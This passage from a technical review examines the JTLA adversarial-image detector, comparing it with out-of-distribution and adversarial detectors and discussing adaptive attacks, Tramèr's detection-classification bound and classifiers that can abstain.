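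MaSF detected an average of 96.4% of OOD images at a 5% false positive rate across 18 combinations of network and datasets, while the best single-layer version detected 64.7%. This gap is much stronger evidence for using many layers than JTLA's own ablations, although it concerns OOD images and not attacks. In the same tests, the Gram-matrix detector averaged 94.9%, and the Mahalanobis detector, tuned without outliers, averaged 86.1%. Computing the MaSF statistics took slightly less time than running the network, whereas computing the Gram-matrix statistics took about 32 times as long as running the network.

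Haroush and colleagues also found that Fisher's statistic worked slightly better across layers than Simes' rule, averaging 96.4% against 95.3%. This agrees with the JTLA ablations, in which the plain product did at least as well as the harmonic mean. MaSF did less well than the Gram-matrix detector in several tests on DenseNet, a type of network that passes each layer's output directly to many later ones. Haroush and colleagues suggest that DenseNet's layers are more strongly correlated, which makes Fisher's statistic noisier. The Fisher variant of JTLA might have the same weakness, but Raghuram and colleagues did not report a test on DenseNet.

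Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, paid more attention to false positives. JTLA estimates its false positive rate from a sample of normal images, and an unlucky sample can make the true rate higher than intended. Their method sorts the p-values of K scores and flags the input if, for any i, the i-th smallest is at most

α i / (K C), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

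Here α is the highest acceptable false positive rate, and ε is a safety margin, unrelated to the limit in PGD. With five scores, α = 0.10 and ε = 1, the method flags an input if its smallest p-value is at most 0.0044, or its two smallest are both at most 0.0088, and so on, up to all five being at most 0.022. If the sample of normal images is large enough, the false positive rate stays below α with a chosen high probability, however strongly the scores depend on one another. The guarantee requires new normal inputs to come from the same distribution as the sample.

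The method can combine different kinds of scores. Magesh and colleagues used Mahalanobis distances and Gram-matrix deviations from several layers, together with an energy score computed from the network's output. The table shows the share of OOD images detected at a 10% false positive rate, for a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10.

| Scores used | SVHN images | ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 82.77% | 85.45% |
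| Mahalanobis, five layers | 87.92% | 96.90% |
| Gram matrix, summed over layers | 96.04% | 92.34% |
| Gram matrix, five layers with the new rule | 95.61% | 92.60% |
| All 11 scores with the new rule | 97.13% | 97.03% |

Replacing a plain sum of the Gram-matrix scores with the new rule hardly changed detection. Adding layers and different kinds of score helped much more. The useful layers also varied with the type of OOD image, which is a good reason not to choose a layer in advance. These results support the suggestion by Raghuram and colleagues that JTLA could use several statistics per layer, although it is not yet known whether JTLA itself would gain as much.

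In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured how an adversarial attack's effect on an image grows from layer to layer. They compared clean images with altered copies in 12 combinations of dataset and network. The change grew at some layer by more than it normally would under harmless alterations, such as cropping, in 87.5% of attacked images but only 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. On average, the largest jump accounted for 70% of the total growth across the layers.

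A change that appears at one layer usually carries over into later ones, so several layers may look unusual even after a concentrated jump. That could be why multiplying the p-values works well in JTLA, even though a rule that looks for one very unusual layer might seem better suited to such a jump.

Yun and colleagues' detector needs only normal images for training. It uses small auxiliary networks to reconstruct earlier layers' representations from a late layer's, and treats large errors concentrated in a few layers as suspicious. It combines this with a measure of how unstable the network's prediction is when the image changes slightly. Yun and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs with 1,000 classes, and included Deep kNN in the comparison. The area under the full ROC curve, as a percentage, was as follows:

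| Attack on ImageNet | Yun and colleagues' detector | Deep kNN |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97.60 | 89.16 |
| PGD | 99.99 | 78.00 |
| CW | 91.19 | 68.91 |

JTLA would be harder to use at ImageNet's scale. With 1,000 classes, it would make 1,001 comparisons per layer, and each class needs its own reference images. ImageNet's standard validation set has 50 images per class, and the five-fold procedure would leave 40 of them for reference. A single image would then change a p-value by 0.025, compared with a little over 0.001 for CIFAR-10. A defender could set aside more labelled images, but would need about 800,000 to match the precision of the CIFAR-10 experiments.

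## Does JTLA withstand an attacker who knows how it works?

FGSM, PGD and CW aim only to fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector will also try to keep the altered image from looking anomalous. Researchers therefore judge detectors by adaptive attacks, which they design with knowledge of the particular defence. A high detection rate against standard attacks is weak evidence that a detector will catch adaptive ones.

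### How earlier defences failed

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, bypassed ten detection methods. They concluded that the properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial images were not intrinsic. Many of the detectors failed even when the attacker did not know which defence was in use.

Designers responded by testing their own defences adaptively. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report that the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been tested adaptively, and circumvented every one. One defence had a reported accuracy of 50% under attack, which a better attack reduced to 0.16%. The original tests had relied heavily on gradients,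 which that defence makes uninformative.

Odds, one of the detectors compared with JTLA, was another of the thirteen. Its designers had reported that it detected 71.4% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by up to 8/255. The new attack always fooled the classifier, and Odds detected none of the images, although it still flagged some normal ones. Odds had relied on side effects of standard attacks that an adversarial image need not have. CW leaves an image so close to the border between two classes that noise easily changes the classifier's answer, and PGD makes the network abnormally confident.

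Tramèr and colleagues advise evaluators to begin with the simplest attack they can devise, aimed at the whole defence or at the part that matters most. The attack should optimise a quantity for which a better value always means a stronger attack. Otherwise, it may fail even if the optimisation is perfect. Evaluators should also try several search methods. No single attack worked on all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues doubt that anyone can automate this kind of test. They conclude that the designers' tests were too weak to support their claims, not that the ideas behind the defences are worthless.

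### The attack on JTLA

Raghuram and colleagues designed an adaptive attack. The attacker knows everything about the classifier but only part of the detector, and may not know the threshold or which layers the detector uses.

The attack targets the nearest neighbours. For an image of class c, the attacker picks a wrong class c′ and looks for a change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + λ log(K_c / K_c′).

The first term is the squared size of the change. K_c is the number of the image's nearest neighbours in class c, summed over all layers, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. If the image shows a cat and c′ is "dog", the attacker wants a barely altered cat image whose neighbours are mostly dogs. Such an image would look typical of the predicted class and atypical of its true class, which would remove both signs that JTLA's adversarial score relies on.

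Neighbour counts change in whole steps, so they give an attacker no useful gradient to follow. Raghuram and colleagues replaced them with a smooth approximation in which closer reference images get more weight.

### Results under the adaptive attack

JTLA still outperformed the other detectors in most comparisons on CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis detector did slightly better than JTLA's aK-LPE variant on pAUC, but it had been trained on images from this same attack.

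On SVHN, Odds had higher average precision than JTLA. JTLA had higher pAUC for small changes, and Odds did for larger ones. Raghuram and colleagues give more weight to the small changes, which they consider more realistic and harder to detect.

The two variants of JTLA differed most on MNIST. Both did well when the changes were small. As the changes grew, the Fisher variant's pAUC fell sharply, while the aK-LPE variant outperformed every other detector. Raghuram and colleagues point out that they had optimised the attack against the Fisher variant, and that larger changes are more likely to succeed. This would explain why the aK-LPE variant held up, since nobody had attacked it directly. Its joint test of all the layers may also make it more robust, but only an attack designed for the aK-LPE variant could show whether it does.

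### Four test statistics compared

The 2020 draft also compared four test statistics within the Fisher variant: the class-count statistic T, the share of neighbours outside the class (the "binomial" statistic), the inverted Trust Score, and local intrinsic dimensionality, which did poorly in every test.

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the other three statistics (class-count, binomial and Trust Score) performed about equally well against standard attacks. Under the adaptive attack, the class-count statistic did better than the other two, which is surprising because the attack targeted it. It may have done better because the attack shifts neighbours from one class to another, which directly lowers the binomial statistic for the predicted class. The class-count statistic also depends on how the remaining neighbours divide among the other classes, which the attack does not account for.

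On MNIST the order reversed, and the binomial and Trust Score statistics did better than the class-count statistic, especially under the adaptive attack. The comparison therefore gives no general reason to prefer one of the three. The draft did not report a test of several statistics used together, which Raghuram and colleagues thought might be harder to evade. There is some reason to doubt this, because Tramèr and colleagues often defeated complicated defences by attacking only one or two components.

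### Why the attack may have been too weak

The attack minimises a ratio of neighbour counts rather than JTLA's final score, so an image can do well on the ratio and still be flagged. On CIFAR-10, the detector finds 37 neighbours at each of eight layers. Suppose an attacker makes all 37 neighbours come from the wrong class at seven layers, but at the eighth they all still come from the true class. The totals are 259 wrong-class neighbours to 37 true-class ones, which is a good result by the attack's measure. But the neighbours at the eighth layer would be very unusual for the predicted class, so the p-value there might be 0.001. The seven layer pairs that include this layer would have p-values at least as small. The product of the p-values would be tiny, and JTLA would probably flag the image.

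Increasing the ratio further can also work against the attacker, because T rises again once the predicted class has more than its expected share of neighbours. The objective is not consistent by the standard of Tramèr and colleagues. The draft describes an alternative that takes the logarithm of the counts at each layer separately, which would give more weight to a layer like the eighth. Its main experiments, however, used the summed version.

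The evaluation could also count an attack as successful when the detector had flagged the image. An attack succeeded if it changed the defended system's class prediction from right to wrong. The 2020 draft defines that prediction through its label-correction rule, so a flagged image could count if its corrected label was wrong. The search looked for the smallest weight λ that produced a success, so it could stop at such an image and never look for one that scored below the detection threshold. A more direct test would require the network to misclassify the image and the detector to accept it.

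The attacker also tried only one wrong class for each image, the one the network ranked second. Another class might have been easier to imitate at the inner layers.

The comparison with other detectors is also hard to interpret, because none of them was tested against an attack designed for it. Odds uses only the output scores, so its good results on SVHN don't show that it is robust, and Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero on CIFAR-10. Deep kNN adds up neighbour counts over the layers, much as the attack does, so the attack's objective fits Deep kNN better than it fits JTLA. This could partly explain JTLA's lead over Deep kNN under this attack.

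Even so, Raghuram and colleagues tested JTLA more thoroughly than many designers had tested their detectors. They assumed an informed attacker and aimed the attack at the inner layers, which JTLA uses to detect anomalies. They also reported the cases in which JTLA lost. Most of the detectors that Tramèr later reviewed in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) had not been tested against adaptive attacks.

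No independent adaptive attack on JTLA appears to have been published, so Jha and colleagues' own attack is the only direct evidence of how JTLA performs against an informed attacker.

### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr assessed JTLA indirectly, using a proof that links detection to classification. He calls a detector robust on an image up to distance ε if the system classifies the original correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within that distance. He proves that any such detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust up to ε/2.

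When someone alters an image x by at most ε/2, the classifier first runs the detector on the altered image. If the detector accepts it, the classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of the altered image for an input that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because x itself is in range. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the robust detector must have labelled it correctly. The search would take far too long in practice, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 gives an equally slow detector robust up to ε.

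This lets researchers check a detector's results against the best robust classifiers, which they have tested much more thoroughly. For JTLA on CIFAR-10, Tramèr used a false positive rate of at most 20%, a miss rate of at most 19% under the adaptive attack, and a 5% error rate on normal images. Even if these errors never overlap, the system handles at least 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56% of images correctly. The attack's changes had a Euclidean length of up to 4, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which is about 7% of the brightness range for each of the 3,072 values if spread evenly. The best classifier he knew of was right on only 10% of images for changes half that size.

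He made the same calculation for three of the detectors that Raghuram and colleagues had compared with JTLA:

| Detector and dataset | Largest change | Implied accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTLA, MNIST | Length 8.9 | At least 74% | 0% |
| JTLA, CIFAR-10 | Length 4.0 | At least 56% | 10% |
| LID, MNIST | Length 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis, CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | At least 81% | 59% |
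| Odds, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | At least 66% | 79% |

The results for 12 of the 14 detectors in the review implied a classifier far better than any known. Tramèr concluded that the attack on JTLA was very unlikely to be close to the worst case and that stronger attacks could probably break JTLA.

The MNIST result is the clearest sign that the attack was weak. A change of length 8.9 is larger than the average distance between an MNIST image and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom could often turn a 1 into a real 7, which no detector should flag. JTLA still caught the attack at least 95% of the time, so the attack was clearly missing easy changes like this one.

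The CIFAR-10 argument is less conclusive. Tramèr did not attack JTLA, and he acknowledges that unlimited computing time might make better classifiers possible, although he sees little evidence for it. He also treats a detection rate against one attack as a claim about all attacks. Raghuram and colleagues reported results only for the attacks they ran, and those results can be correct even if JTLA is easy to defeat.

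Passing Tramèr's check proves little either. Odds passes it, since 66% is below 79%, yet an adaptive attack had defeated Odds completely.

Tramèr attributed part of the problem to a lack of strong evaluation guidelines and benchmarks for detectors. Some newer detectors have been tested more broadly. Yun and colleagues, for example, tested theirs against adaptive attacks and at low false positive rates. They also analysed the gradients of the attack objective, which helps show whether an attack failed only because its gradients were uninformative.

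### Later work on classifiers that can abstain

Raghuram and Jha later helped develop classifiers that are trained to resist attacks and can also reject an input. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object that Tramèr's measure does not penalize the rejection of altered images. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to step in. Chen and colleagues found that CCAT, an earlier classifier of this kind, rejected only 1.82% of unaltered MNIST images, but for 99.3% of the test images it rejected some version with changes no larger than 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale. An attacker could therefore make the classifier reject almost every image. The published tests of JTLA do not measure how often it flags slightly altered images that the network would still classify correctly.

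Chen and colleagues therefore penalize rejecting small changes more than rejecting large ones. One of their penalty functions is (1 − r/ε)^t, where r is the size of the change and ε is the largest change considered. With t = 1 and ε = 8/255, the penalty is 0.75 for rejecting a change of 2/255 and 0.25 for rejecting one of 6/255. The penalty for a wrong answer is always 1.

They also prove how much rejection can help in a two-class problem. Their system adds rejection to an ordinary classifier, rejecting every input within a distance sε of the border between the two classes. Rejecting an altered input counts as an error only if the change is at most αε. The system's error rate for changes up to ε is no higher than the original classifier's for changes up to the larger of (α + s)ε and (1 − s)ε. If rejecting an altered input never counts as an error, α is 0, and choosing s = 1/2 gives ε/2, the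 same factor of two that Tramèr found. With α = 1/2, the best choice is s = 1/4, which gives 3ε/4. With α = 1, rejection brings no guaranteed benefit.

Their own method, CPR, combines a rejection rule based on this analysis with adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. JTLA does not require such training. On CIFAR-10, under strong adaptive attacks, CPR reduced the total loss from errors and rejections by at least 7.3% compared with existing methods, including for types of attack it had not trained on.
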